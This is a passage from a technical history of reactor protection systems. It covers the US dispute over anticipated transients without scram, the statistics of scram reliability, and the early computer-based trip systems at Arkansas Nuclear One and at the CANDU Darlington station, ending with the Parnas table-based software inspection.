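Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues (1977), in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, reviewed the study's draft for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund. They considered the method sound, but noted that the analysts had searched for common-cause failures throughout without a systematic procedure. The same gap was central to an argument about whether reactors could fail to scram.

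### Reactors that might not shut down

Ordinary upsets in a reactor can become serious if the control rods stay out. If valves in the main steam line close, for instance, the heat no longer reaches the turbine, and the pressure rises. A scram limits the rise. Without one, the pressure may threaten the reactor vessel and its pipes, and the core may begin to melt unless something else brings down power and pressure within a few minutes. Regulators called an upset of this kind, combined with a failure to scram, an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS.

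In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned that a common cause could disable a reactor's protection system just when such an upset occurred. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff asked the manufacturers to study the problem. The manufacturers replied that the probability of such a failure was negligible, although the resulting pressure could break the vessel or its piping.

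The staff were not satisfied, and explained their position in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Technical report on anticipated transients without scram for water-cooled power reactors* (1973), usually known as WASH-1270. As NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) later restated it, they argued that frequent upsets, strict safety goals and a growing number of reactors together required extraordinary reliability, and that it was hard to show that a single system had it. They did not claim that scram systems were unreliable.

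The staff wanted a second shutdown system, separate from the first and different in design, for reactors whose builders applied for construction permits after October 1976. They wanted changes to most earlier reactors that would keep the consequences acceptable if the rods failed to enter the core. WASH-1270 also set a goal that accidents releasing more radiation than federal guidelines allowed should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, and failures to scram could account for only a tenth of that. The staff assumed that each reactor would need a scram about once a year, so the system could fail on only one demand in ten million.

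The industry answered that scram systems were already reliable enough for regulators to disregard such accidents when approving a design. Gerald Lellouche of EPRI titled his 1977 EPRI Journal article "ATWS—Impact of a Nonproblem". The two sides estimated reliability from different operating histories. NRC gave these estimates in 1978.

| Estimate | Experience counted | Failures counted | Failures per million demands (50% confidence) |
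|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1270 | About 1,600 reactor-years, naval reactors included | 2 | 69 |
| EPRI | About 110,000 scrams, most of them naval | 0 | 3 |
| NRC staff, 1978 | Nearly 700 reactor-years of power reactors | 1 | 110 |

The naval figures were classified, and the NRC staff believed that EPRI had misinterpreted them. The staff also found an arithmetic error that had halved EPRI's estimate. A larger question was whether to count a failure at Kahl, a German power reactor with a scram system from General Electric.

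Technicians at Kahl replaced all the scram relays with a new set, which passed its tests before the reactor restarted. About two weeks later, a routine test showed that none of the relays would open. Their maker had not properly heat-cured a protective coating. The coils were kept energised so that a loss of power would open the relays, and the heat from the current hardened the coating until the contacts stuck together. The trouble apparently began when the maker moved production to another factory and the curing process changed slightly.

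EPRI left Kahl out because engineers had since corrected the fault, a principle it called rectifiability. NRC replied with the example of a system that can fail in ten ways, each of which occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years, and correcting it reduces the failure rate by only a tenth. Nobody knew how many ways a scram system could fail, so nobody could calculate how much the correction at Kahl had reduced the failure rate. A partial failure of the same kind had also turned up during tests at the Monticello reactor in Minnesota before it began operating.

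### A reliability nobody could test

Even with Kahl left out, operating experience could not have shown that the systems met the goal. A system that fails on one demand in a million has an even chance of getting through 693,000 demands without a failure, so engineers would need at least that many successes in a row to claim one in a million with 50 per cent confidence. With one full test a month, this takes 58,000 reactor-years, and 95 per cent confidence takes about 250,000. Only about 150 power reactors were operating worldwide, so even 50 per cent confidence would have taken nearly 400 years without a failure. WASH-1270's goal was ten times stricter than one in a million. The Canadian target for a shutdown system was one in a thousand, which 250 reactor-years without a failure would support with 95 per cent confidence.

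EPRI tried to shorten the wait by counting more tests. It argued that the electrical part of the protection system in a boiling water reactor was tested 100 to 200 times a year. NRC staff answered that most of these tests covered one channel at a time, while they were worried about all the channels failing together. A complete test happened only once a month. Kahl supported the staff's caution about testing in general, because a test finds only the kinds of fault its designers thought to look for.

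The other method was to calculate reliability from the parts. General Electric (1978) told NRC that it had spent eight man-years analysing its scram system, covering 659 ways parts could fail and 72 common causes, each of which could make several parts fail. It calculated 0.8 failures per million demands. NRC's working figure was 30 per million, even with some allowance for improvements in future designs. General Electric concluded that its reactors needed no changes.

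Erdmann and colleagues stated the assumption behind such calculations. They argued that if a careful analysis found no common-cause failures, or led engineers to remove those it found, any that remained would add little to the risk. The NRC's staff thought this unproven, because no analysis could guarantee a complete list, and they gave little weight to estimates built up from component data. The relay flaw at Kahl supports the staff's view, because the scram relays had a long record of success and the flaw came from a change at the factory.

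Erdmann and colleagues' result also depended heavily on a single assumption. One common cause, human error that would miscalibrate or damage many switches, accounted for 84 per cent of the failure probability they calculated for a boiling water reactor. They lacked the information to analyse this cause, so they took its value from the *Reactor Safety Study*, though they thought it too high. *Anticipated transients without scram*, a later article on EPRI's work, defends such models on the similar ground that they predicted significantly more failures than had occurred. That is reassuring about the failures the models included, but it gives no estimate of those the analysts had missed.

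By 1978 the staff had relaxed the goal to one unacceptable failure in a million reactor-years. They had also raised their estimate of upsets that would have serious consequences without a scram to about six a year. With their scram failure probability of 30 per million, one of these upsets would coincide with a failed scram about every 5,000 reactor-years, still about 200 times more often than the goal allowed.

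It seemed impractical to reduce upsets enough to close that gap. A second shutdown system had been required, but a reactor has no room for a duplicate set of rods, and no manufacturer had proposed a fully acceptable alternative. The staff therefore recommended equipment to limit the damage if the rods failed to enter the core. In a boiling water reactor, this equipment would stop the pumps that circulate water through the core, so more steam bubbles would form and the power would fall. A larger, automatic system would then inject boron, which absorbs neutrons and stops the chain reaction.

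General Electric objected that this backup could also act needlessly. The company assumed one spurious boron injection every ten years, each followed by a month of cleaning, and put the cost at $60 million over a plant's life. The NRC's staff estimated that their proposals would cost $1 million to $43 million per plant. They also chose fixed engineering criteria over a full probability calculation for each reactor, because nine years of discussion had not produced agreement on the data or the models.

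The next major failure was in the mechanical and hydraulic equipment that moves the control rods, which General Electric had considered less of a problem in its analysis than the sensors and electrical logic. In June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant with General Electric reactors, pressed the scram buttons, and 76 of 185 control rods failed to go fully in. Each rod had its own piston, but half of the pistons discharged their water into the same volume, and a blockage there probably held the rods back. It took four scrams and nearly 15 minutes to insert them all. The NRC adopted a binding rule in 1984, after automatic scrams also failed at the Salem plant in 1983.

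## Software enters the protection system, 1972 to 1984

Rasmussen had pointed out that one faulty element in a semiconductor circuit could change a trip's logic unpredictably. A computer, whose logic is a list of instructions in memory, had the same problem on a larger scale. During the 1970s, a committee of the International Purdue Workshop, a group of engineers who wrote guidelines for industrial computers, studied how far a plant could depend on a computer for its safety. The committee's papers, many of them working drafts, appear in Purdue University's *Significant Accomplishments and Documentation of the International Purdue Workshop* (1977).

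### Programs that test their own computer

Schüller, one of the committee's authors, worked on reactor protection at the Technical University of Munich. He observed that the effect of a processor fault depends on what the program is doing when the fault appears, so the same fault may be harmless at one moment and dangerous at another. He therefore assumed that any fault could be dangerous and looked for a way to make every fault trigger a trip.

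His method checked the computer much more thoroughly than a plain watchdog timer would. The computer sent a regular train of pulses to a small external supervision unit, which started the safety action if the pulse rate left an allowed band. Inside the computer, test programs ran alongside the protection program and cut off the pulses when they found a fault. They tested the processor's instructions, the memory, and the inputs and outputs, and checked that the protection program went through its steps in the right order. Some tests ran in a fixed cycle and found faults within 200 milliseconds. The rest ran when the processor had time to spare and took up to 60 seconds.

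Rasmussen had warned that automatic testing often moves the reliability problem into the testing equipment. Schüller's design partly addresses this problem. The test programs run on the computer they check, but the supervision unit is simple, separate hardware, and a computer too badly damaged to test itself will probably stop sending pulses at the right rate.

Engineers at the German reactor builder Kraftwerk Union tried the method on an AEG 60-10 computer. While the program ran, they forced the output of each integrated circuit in turn to 0 volts and to 5 volts, and timed the supervision unit's response. The final version of the test programs caught every simulated fault that could disturb the program, 97.5 per cent of them within 200 milliseconds. The average detection time was about 0.85 seconds. The trial covered only signals stuck at one value. Schüller knew of no way to simulate broken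 connections without destroying the computer, and he thought the procedure practical only for small machines. He expected the German reactors Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg to use the programs.

He also worked out what happens if the tests are incomplete. Suppose a fraction *u* of faults escapes them and stays hidden until the next scram, on average 50 days later. The mean time to detect a fault is then

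(1 − *u*) × 0.85 seconds + *u* × 50 days.

The mean is 72 minutes if the tests miss one fault in a thousand, and 12 hours if they miss one in a hundred. Running the tests twice as fast would change either figure by less than a second, so Schüller concluded that faster testing becomes pointless unless the tests also catch more kinds of fault. He thought it hardly possible to prove that they caught every kind.

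Tests that miss some faults are still useful. Under two-out-of-three voting, two computers must fail before the system misses a demand, so tests that catch 99 per cent of faults make a missed demand about 10,000 times less likely. That figure assumes that the computers fail independently, and it excludes mistakes in the program, which the tests cannot find because a working computer executes wrong instructions as written.

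Schüller and the German Federal Railways engineer Schwier wrote in another of the committee's papers that they knew of no fail-safe computer for industrial use. Designers would therefore have to build fail-safe systems from computers that were not fail-safe.

### Checking the answer by a different route

Lauber, of the University of Stuttgart, addressed programming errors, which voting cannot detect if all the computers run the same program.

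In his paper for Purdue University, Lauber reviewed the available remedies for software errors. Programming rules could reduce errors and testing could reveal them, but neither could prove that none remained. Mathematical proof worked only for fairly small programs, and he judged it practically impossible for a realistic one of 16,000 to 64,000 instruction words. Engineers would also have to repeat the proof each time the program changed, which happened often. Separate teams could each write the whole program, but Lauber thought this hardly practicable. Researchers later tested the idea by experiment.

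He proposed what he called functional diversity, in which a short second program checks the main program's result in a different way instead of repeating the calculation. If the result is a number, the second program estimates whether the value is physically possible. For example, if the main program for the steam-heated vessel calculates how much heat the reaction is giving off, the second program could compare that figure with the most heat the reagents could release. If the result is a yes or no, the second program reaches its own decision by a different strategy.

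Lauber expected the second program to be cheap, because it could be short and the same programmers could write it. He also thought a licensing authority would easily understand its purpose, just as anyone understands why a car has two separate brakes. But he gave no data for his assumption that errors in the two programs had a negligible chance of cancelling out. Programmers who misunderstand the process may repeat the mistake in both programs. A rough estimate also catches only large errors. If someone types a trip limit of 165 °C instead of 150 °C, a test of what is physically possible will miss the mistake.

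### Three places for the monitor

Riley, who wrote the committee's paper on loss prevention, worked for the Oil Insurance Association, a pool of about 40 American fire insurers. He asked which of a plant's defences would remain if the computer failed or a fire next door reached it.

Riley wanted the instruments on critical control loops to light a lamp at a moderate deviation, sound an alarm at a larger one, and shut the process down at a still larger one. He also wanted operators to be able to check the alarms and shutdowns without upsetting the plant. He warned that instruments that each fail safe can be dangerous together. If the air supply fails, for example, one valve may close to keep a toxic product inside the vessel and another to keep cooling water from flooding it. Each closure may be sensible on its own, but together they seal in a hot reaction and stop its cooling.

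Where a computer moved the valves directly, Riley recommended a spare computer and, for the critical loops, hardware that let an operator raise or lower a valve by hand. Where the computer only adjusted the targets of ordinary controllers, as Aiken's did, those controllers could take over by themselves. Riley wanted operators to be able to take control from a computer that was still running but had a programming error.

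These papers describe the parts of three possible arrangements, and the steam-heated vessel shows how they differ.

In the cheapest arrangement, the monitor is one more task in the control computer. The computer reads a thermometer, sets the steam valve, and checks whether the temperature has passed 150 °C. If its processor halts with the valve open, the vessel loses its controller and its monitor at once. Schüller's pulse unit would catch that failure, provided it can shut off the steam independently. It would not catch a faulty input circuit that keeps giving a reading of 115 °C while the vessel heats up. This fault causes the overheating and also hides it from the monitor, as a faulty shared thermometer would. A programmer who changes the control program can also damage the check by accident.

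In the second arrangement, the monitor has its own computer, thermometer and valve, so no single failure of the control computer can disable it. A stuck thermometer or frozen output in the monitor does no harm until the monitor is needed. A single mistake in the monitor's program or stored limit can still make the arrangement fail.

Riley's spare computer differed from this second arrangement. It was there to take over control, and he wanted the main computer to update the spare's memory continuously so that the changeover would be smooth. A wrong target temperature would be copied over the same link, and the spare would take over with the main computer's error.

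The third arrangement adds a hard-wired trip, such as a relay that opens when a separate thermometer reads above 150 °C. No program error can affect it. A single welded contact or stuck thermometer stops it from working, but engineers know these faults well and can find them with proof tests. The trip can respond only to something an instrument measures, and some dangers have to be calculated. Engineers added computers to the trip logic of an American reactor to calculate one of these dangers.

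### What the Arkansas computers calculated

Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 was the first commercial reactor in the United States with computers in its protection system. It was still the only one in 1982, according to *Signal Isolation Device and Stored Program Digital Computer Problems* (Rohrdanz, 1982), a review for the NRC. Its maker, Combustion Engineering, called the computers core protection calculators.

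They guarded against two ways of overheating the fuel. In the first, water stops cooling a fuel rod properly. Small steam bubbles on the rod's surface carry heat away well, but above a certain heat flow they merge into a film of steam that insulates the rod, and its temperature jumps. Engineers express the margin as the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), which is the heat flow at which the film would form divided by the actual heat flow at the same spot. If the film would form at 150 units and the hottest spot gives off 100, the DNBR is 1.5. At a DNBR of 1, there is no margin left. In the second, a length of fuel produces so much heat that it melts from the centre outwards.

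No instrument measures either margin directly. The DNBR depends on the pressure, temperature and flow of the water, and on how power is distributed through the core, which changes as the control rods move. An analogue circuit, which represents each quantity by a voltage, can combine a few such signals by a fixed formula. Unless it also calculates the power distribution, its trip setting must always allow for an unfavourable one. This is safe, but the reactor must then run at lower power or sometimes trip when the real margin is still ample. A computer can recalculate the margin continually, which allows the trip to be set closer to the true limit.

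The last step was still a simple comparison with a limit, as Rasmussen had recommended. But a long program now calculated the number being compared, so an error in the program would make the comparison worthless.

The system had six computers. Four were the core protection calculators, one for each channel of the protection system. Each took readings from its own sensors, calculated the two margins and sent a trip signal to its channel if either was too small. The reactor tripped when at least two of the four channels had trip signals.

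The other two computers, the rod-position calculators, looked for control rods out of line with their group. Such a rod distorts the power distribution and creates a hot spot. To account for any deviations, the two computers sent each of the four core protection calculators a penalty factor, a number that reduced the calculated margin. The rod signals came in through isolation amplifiers, and the penalty factors went out through isolated links.

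Each core protection calculator had 64 kilobytes of memory. Besides the protection calculations, it ran separate programs for scheduling, system testing, startup and the operator's panel. Operators used this panel to enter constants that change with time and the state of the reactor, such as corrections for a tilt in the power distribution.

These computers had to meet the same regulations as relays, including the rules on single failures, independent channels and testing while the reactor ran. Adams and Svoboda reviewed these rules for the NRC in *Interim Criteria for the Use of Programmable Digital Devices* (1984). They noted that many of the rules predated mature computer technology, but found that none prohibited computers and considered the principles sound.

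### Six years of incident reports

Rohrdanz's review began as a search for failures of isolation devices. American plants had to report certain kinds of unusual events to the NRC, and Rohrdanz searched the reports filed between January 1976 and June 1982. He found many more problems with computers, so he included those too.

The isolators had done fairly well. No report described one that let a fault pass back from its output to its input, but some drifted or failed to pass a signal on. At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, poor capacitors moved trip settings in the unsafe direction. Arkansas had nine failures of optical isolators, which carry a signal across a gap as light.

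The computers had 32 problems.

| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 10 |
| Equipment outside the computer | 2 |
| Error in a program | 2 |
| Wrong constants | 1 |
| Operator error | 1 |
| Unknown | 16 |

All 16 problems of unknown cause occurred at Arkansas, where only ten problems had an identified cause. In several of the 16, a computer stopped, technicians restarted it, it passed its tests, and they returned it to service. One calculator restarted by itself while technicians were looking for the fault. Another restarted by itself three times within 12 hours, and staff suspected the room was too hot. Twice in 1980 the program in one channel halted and its watchdog timer ran out, as it should have, but nobody found out why the program had halted.

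Rohrdanz supposed that the unexplained problems were a mixture of hardware and software faults, but could not say how many there were of each. The table therefore does not show that software was more reliable than hardware. Software faults may well be over-represented among the unexplained problems, because a rare program error leaves nothing to find after a restart, whereas a broken circuit card can be found and replaced.

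The review has other limits. It was an informal interim report that had not itself been fully reviewed. Rohrdanz selected from about 21,000 accumulated reports, some 6,000 of them on instruments and control equipment, using categories the plants had assigned. Each report was a one-page summary, often due before anyone understood the cause, and he did not contact plants or manufacturers. Some causes listed as unknown may have been found later. Comparisons between Arkansas and other plants are also uneven, because the failure of a computer in the trip logic is more likely to cause a reportable event than the failure of one that only prints data.

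Rohrdanz considered the number of problems at Arkansas excessive. Similar microcomputers typically had one hardware failure in 10,000 hours, and he thought the rate there was much higher. At the typical rate, six computers running continuously would fail about ten times in two years. His summaries list 23 problems at Arkansas in 1979 and 1980, not all of them hardware failures, and only three in the following year and a half. The rate was perhaps twice the typical one at first and then fell below it, which looks more like the troubles of a new installation than a permanent defect. As a check, he proposed comparing Arkansas with the start-up of a similar plant that had hard-wired protection, such as the second reactor at Calvert Cliffs.

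None of the summaries describes a reactor that failed to scram when it needed to. Many of the failures at Arkansas tripped the channel in which they occurred, but most of these did not stop the plant because it took two channels to trip the reactor. Two incidents matter more than the rest because they affected more than one channel.

On 20 August 1979 the reactor tripped although nothing was wrong with the core. Dirty contacts on an input card had led to penalty factors that falsely indicated to the core protection calculators that rods were badly out of line. The calculators responded correctly to those inputs: they calculated too small a margin and tripped the reactor. Staff then set all the calculators to ignore the rod-position inputs until the contacts were cleaned. The plant had four calculators so that a fault in one would not matter, but all four took numbers from the same two machines.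 Isolation could not stop a wrong value sent as an ordinary signal, as with the reactor detector shared between control and protection, although here the error was on the safe side.

In the other incident, in November 1981, staff found that the calculators had been working without the right penalty factors in their DNBR calculation. The reactor at first seemed to have been running outside its permitted limits, but a later analysis showed that the missing correction had only a small effect and that the reactor had stayed within them. The plant brought in procedures to make sure staff used the right values in future.

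This was a mild case of the kind of failure that defeats a monitor even when it runs on its own computer. Nothing had broken, so a self-test would have found no fault, and comparing the channels would not have revealed a number that was wrong in all of them. The protection depended on people entering the right values. The consequences were small because the error was small, not because of the system's design.

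For future systems, Rohrdanz recommended running components for a time before installation to weed out early failures, adding more self-checking, and having programs independently reviewed. He also favoured using different hardware and software in different channels, but only to a limited extent, because maintenance staff would have to master several systems and might make more mistakes.

### Rules for the next computers

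Adams and Svoboda, who worked at the same Idaho laboratory as Rohrdanz, proposed criteria to the NRC in 1984 for every computer that could affect a reactor's safety, including those in the control system. Official inquiries after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had criticised the practice of classing only some equipment as "safety-related", because important accidents could begin in the rest.

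Adams and Svoboda therefore divided computers into three classes. Class I computers shut the reactor down or start emergency equipment. Class II computers, such as those that control the plant, are not part of the protection system, but their failure could create a demand on it or interfere with it. Class III includes computers for logging data, developing and testing programs, and calculating calibration values.

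A Class I computer may send data to a Class II computer as long as this does not slow its own protective work. A Class II computer may send a message to only one protective channel at a time. A person must start the transfer, the control room must show that the channel is bypassed, and someone must have tested and verified the data beforehand. These rules give staff a chance to notice an error in the data before it reaches a second channel, but they do not help if staff repeat the error in all four channels.

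Channels in Class I may not send messages to each other. Each may only send its decision, one way, to the logic that counts the votes. The Arkansas design, in which two computers sent penalty factors to all four channels, appears to break this rule. Following the rule would require giving each channel its own way to work out rod positions, with extra sensors or wiring.

Operators could not type data directly into a Class I computer either. Constants would have to come through the controlled transfer from Class II, where a program would first check them. The check would catch a value outside its expected range, but might not catch the omission of a correction that everyone had forgotten.

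Every protective channel also needed an operations monitor, an independent device that checks whether the computer is still working properly. Schüller's supervision unit is one way to build such a device. It adds a second layer of monitoring, but it can be much simpler than the computer it checks.

Adams and Svoboda wanted different channels to use programs of different designs, so that the system would never depend on a single design. Separate groups could write the programs from a common statement of what the system must do, using different computer families and different compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. A mistake in the common statement would still reach every version. Some channels could instead use a technology other than computers. The criteria also called for the plant's Class II computers to back up the reactor protection functions, using different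 hardware and programs written by a different group.

The one exemption allowed identical programs in all channels if their task was very simple and they were small enough for engineers to gain real confidence in them by testing. Adams and Svoboda put the upper limit at roughly 1,000 to 2,000 statements, with as few loops as possible. They also wanted Class I programs to run through one simple cycle and make minimal use of interrupts, signals that make a processor drop one task and begin another. The scheduling program at Arkansas relied on interrupts.

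The reason for keeping programs small is that each independent yes-or-no decision doubles the number of routes through them. A program with 20 decisions has about a million routes, which a computer running 1,000 tests a second could try in 17 minutes. With 40 decisions there are about a trillion routes, and testing them all at that rate would take 35 years. A program of 2,000 statements can easily contain more than 40 decisions, so the proposed limit does not guarantee that anyone can test every route. Adams and Svoboda suggested statistical methods for judging the result, and gave no derivation for the limit.

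A program that compares a temperature with 150 °C easily fits the exemption, but a DNBR calculation probably doesn't, because it combines many measurements and corrections. Designers who needed such a calculation would have to develop a second program or keep part of the system out of software. Canadian engineers faced a similar choice as they put computers into the shutdown systems of CANDU reactors.

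## The CANDU shutdown computers, 1975 to 1990

Canadian engineers used computers to control reactors for years before they used them to determine when to shut one down. The core of their reactor, the CANDU, sits in a tank of heavy water, which slows neutrons and so sustains the chain reaction. Gilbert described both kinds of computer in *Control and safety computers in CANDU power stations* (1985). He worked for Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that developed the reactors.

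### Two computers for control

The prototype plant, Douglas Point, had a single computer that regulated power, monitored temperatures and scanned for alarms. Every commercial CANDU plant after it had two control computers. Both received all the measurements and ran identical programs, but only one operated the plant. When hardware or software checks found a fault in that computer, the system disconnected its outputs and connected the standby's, either for one control function or for all of them. Gilbert put the availability of these pairs at 99.8 per cent over more than 50 system-years, or about 18 hours out of service a year.

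The designers wanted to do without manual backup, and the standby computer helped keep the plant running when a computer broke down. Like the spare computer that Riley recommended, it did not protect against an error that both machines shared.

### Two ways to stop the reactor

Since the mid-1970s, CANDU reactors have had two shutdown systems that are independent of the control computers and of each other. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes the pair at Darlington, a four-reactor station east of Toronto. Shutdown System One uses gravity and springs to drop 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Shutdown System Two injects a neutron-absorbing solution of gadolinium nitrate into the heavy water through eight nozzles. A fault that held the rods out, like the one at Browns Ferry, would not affect the injection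 system.

Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board made two shutdown systems compulsory in 1977. *The Use of Two Shutdown Systems in Reactors* applied to every reactor licensed for construction after 1 January that year, unless the board approved an exception. The two systems had to differ in design and be physically and functionally separate from each other and from the control system. Each had to be able to stop the reactor alone, and partial operation of one must not make the other ineffective. The control computers could also reduce power, but designers could not count on this in their safety analysis. They only had to show that normal control would not hinder a shutdown.

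Each shutdown system had three channels with two-out-of-three voting. For each accident considered in the design, every channel used two different measurements, so a channel could still respond if one measurement failed to show the danger. Gilbert adds that operators in the control room had to be able to test the whole system, from the sensor to the shutdown mechanism.

At Darlington, the behaviour of the second shutdown system depended partly on the first. For certain measurements, devices called power rundown discriminators blocked the injection if the rods had already worked. Their name suggests that they detected falling power, and they were presumably meant to avoid the need to clean the heavy water after every trip. If a discriminator wrongly indicated that the rods had worked, it could block the injection when the reactor needed it.

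### One in a thousand, twice

The board wanted each shutdown system to be unavailable less than one-thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year, which means failing on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Hessel explains in *C-98--Reliability of Systems Important to Safety in a Nuclear Facility* that Canada had set overall risk targets for its reactors from the start, but nobody could demonstrate at the time that a plant met them. The board therefore gradually introduced targets for the separate safety systems, and engineers could check a target of one in a thousand by testing.

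The Atomic Energy Control Board's earlier safety analyses had assumed that any one safety system might fail during an accident. For a plant with two suitable shutdown systems, the Board accepted that at least one would work, so the designer did not have to analyse an accident in which the reactor failed to shut down. The Board based this on a judgement about the design, not on a combined failure probability. Two systems that each fail once in a thousand demands would both fail once in a million only if their failures were independent. The Board's decision resolved for CANDU reactors much of what American engineers were still arguing about under the name ATWS.

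Even a rare common cause can make the multiplied failure rate much too low. If one in a hundred failures of the rods has a cause that also disables the injection, the two systems fail together about once in 100,000 demands, ten times as often as the multiplication predicts. Tests of each system against its own target would not reveal the difference. The Darlington systems did share some possible causes of failure. AECL developed both, and both protected against the same list of accidents, so both might miss an accident that was not on the list.

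### Computers that only displayed data

Gilbert divides the use of computers in these shutdown systems into three stages. The first began with a monitoring computer at each of the two Bruce stations in Ontario. Smaller computers collected readings from every channel of the safety systems and sent them over optical fibres to a central machine, which displayed them to the operators. Analogue instruments and relays still made every trip decision.

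The monitoring computer was originally meant to show how close the neutron measurements were to their trip limits. The designers then added trends, stored histories and alarms for impaired equipment. During a test, the computer also recorded the value at which a channel tripped, which could show that a limit had drifted even though the channel still worked. If the computer failed, operators would lose information, but the relays could still shut down the reactor.

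### Inside a programmable comparator

Computers then became part of the trip logic itself. Some trip functions in the CANDU 600, a 600-megawatt design, needed more elaborate logic than a comparison with a limit. From July 1982, small computers called programmable digital comparators carried out these functions in place of analogue comparators. Relays and analogue instruments continued to handle the other trips.

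Each comparator had 4 kilobytes of program memory, far less than an Arkansas calculator, and no screen, disc or keyboard. Its program ran in a single loop that read the inputs, made the decisions and set the outputs. The designers allowed no interrupts, which made the order of events predictable and the timing much easier to check.

On alternate passes, the trip routines worked on stored test data instead of readings from the plant. If a channel had to trip at 100 units and the test data contained a reading of 110, any result other than a decision to trip revealed a fault. The test ran the same instructions that would be needed in an accident, and it repeated without waiting for a technician. The drawback was that the computer checked plant readings on only half of its passes.

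Test data already in memory cannot reveal a stuck sensor, and may also bypass a faulty input circuit. Other routines therefore continuously checked the input and output equipment, the memory, the stored programs and data, and the computer's instructions. Like Schüller's tests, these checks would not detect a wrong rule in the program, since the stored expected answer would probably be wrong too.

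On each pass, the program also checked that all its parts had run in the right order. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* reproduces code from the later Darlington trip computers that shows how such a check can work. Every routine has a number, and a list gives the order in which the routines must run. The program counts the routines that have started and, separately, those that have finished. When a routine starts, it adds one to the first count and checks that its own number is at that position in the list. It then makes the same check at the position one beyond the second count. If the previous routine started but never finished, the second count is too low and this check fails. Any mismatch calls a routine for fatal errors.

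The comparator's program was stored in read-only memory, so a fault could not overwrite it during operation. A watchdog timer tripped the channel if the computer stopped or if the computer's self-checks detected a fault.

These measures resemble the criteria that Adams and Svoboda proposed in the United States two years later. The measures suited a small program with a narrow task. At Darlington, AECL and the utility Ontario Hydro gave the computers much more to do.

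### Fifteen computers at Darlington

Darlington was the first CANDU station to use computers for all the functions of both shutdown systems. Each reactor had 15 shutdown computers.

| Computer | Number per reactor | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 6, one per channel | Reads the sensors and makes the trip decisions |
| Display/test | 6, one per channel | Displays the channel's readings and passes on test commands |
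| Monitor | 2, one per shutdown system | Collects data from three channels and guides operators through tests |
| Safety system monitor | 1 | Brings information from both shutdown systems to the operator's desk |

This division kept displays, discs and keyboards separate from the computers that had to act in an emergency. Each trip computer sent its readings to the display/test computer in its channel, which converted them into bar graphs and passed them to the monitor. The trip computer could shut the reactor down without a reply. Its program loop repeated every 50 to 65 milliseconds, while the monitor received new data about every two seconds.

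The computers communicated with each other only over optical fibres, which also served as isolation devices. Most of the time, data flowed only away from the trip computers.

Operators sometimes had to send data the other way, to test a channel or to recalibrate the detectors that measure the neutrons in the core. An interlock allowed these transmissions to reach only one channel of each shutdown system at a time. The designers built it into the circuits that connect the optical fibres, outside the computers, so an error in a monitor's program could not override it. If the monitor sent bad data to one channel, the other two could still trip the reactor. But as at Arkansas, staff could give every channel the same wrong value, one channel at a time.

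The two shutdown systems used different trip computers, one type from General Automation and the other from Digital Equipment Corporation. The remaining nine computers all came from General Automation, so only the machines that made the decisions differed in hardware. Gilbert expected programmers to write the trip software in FORTRAN, but the second system's programs were eventually in Pascal. Both systems also had some code in assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions.

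The two systems also counted votes differently. In Shutdown System One, relays counted the votes, and any two tripped channels would trip the system, whatever had tripped them. In Shutdown System Two, software counted the votes separately for each measurement. A false high pressure reading in one channel and a false high power reading in another would therefore trip the first system but not the second.

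The programs were small for control software but too large to inspect quickly. Ontario Hydro counted 2,547 executable lines and nearly 20,000 lines of comments in the trip software for Shutdown System One. Adams and Svoboda thought testing alone could not give real confidence in a program that large.

### What the regulator doubted

The board told Ontario Hydro in June 1982 that it had no objection in principle to computers in the shutdown systems, but asked for a system as simple as earlier ones. In 1985 the board's auditors found that the developers had not always followed their own software plan, and its staff were concerned that coding had begun before anyone issued a specification. By early 1987, discrepancies in the documents had left the staff unsure whether the programs met the requirements, and they warned that the software might delay the station's licence.

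Asmis had directed the regulatory division that had to approve the software, and he later explained the difficulty in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. The board already had a list of accidents in which the shutdown systems must respond, but it did not know how or how often software would fail, and it had no way to measure software's reliability.

Asmis contrasted a program with a reactor's concrete containment building. If the building withstands 1.15 times its design pressure in a test, engineers can expect it to withstand all lower pressures. But a program that gives the right answer for two almost identical readings may still give a wrong one for a reading between them. Asmis also gave little credit to diverse programs, because he thought separate teams tend to make related mistakes. The board therefore wanted evidence from the code itself.

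In 1987 it hired David Parnas, a software researcher then at Queen's University in Ontario. He judged the documents too poor for anyone to establish whether the software was adequate. He recommended random testing, better documents and a new program structure based on information hiding. In this structure, each module conceals a design decision that may change, so other parts of the program do not depend on it and reviewers can examine one part at a time.

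Ontario Hydro and AECL refused to restructure the code. They had modelled it on the relay and analogue system at Bruce, it had done well in tests, and nobody had found a safety problem in it. They were reasonably concerned that a rewrite might introduce new errors, but Ontario Hydro's position weakened in November 1988, when its internal review concluded that the software fell short of its original design standards and compared poorly with an international standard for nuclear software.

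Parnas also objected to some of the self-checking code because he considered it meaningless and thought it made the program harder to understand. A check that detects hardware faults can thus make mistakes in the program harder to find. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at the University of California whom Ontario Hydro had hired, also suggested removing some of the self-checking code, though she otherwise thought the code reviewable. AECL agreed to remove the self-checks Parnas objected to. The code that Kelly reproduces, last revised in July 1989, still contains the check on running order.

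By January 1989 a rewrite would have badly delayed the station. To break the impasse, Parnas proposed that engineers work backwards from the existing code and show that it met its requirements and did nothing else.

### Comparing the code with tables

The inspection relied on the idea that a piece of code can be described entirely by how it changes the values in memory, whatever steps it takes. Suppose a routine must trip a channel when a pressure reaches 100 units. It must cancel the trip only when the pressure falls to 98, so that the decision doesn't switch back and forth near the limit. A table can state this whole requirement.

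| Pressure | Decision after this pass |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | Trip |
| Between 98 and 100 | Same as after the previous pass |
| 98 or less | No trip |

The rows must cover every possible pressure without overlapping, which makes omissions and contradictions easier to see. An analyst then derives a second table from the code. If the programmer wrote "more than 100" instead of "100 or more", the two tables differ at exactly 100, even though tests at 99 and 101 would both have passed.

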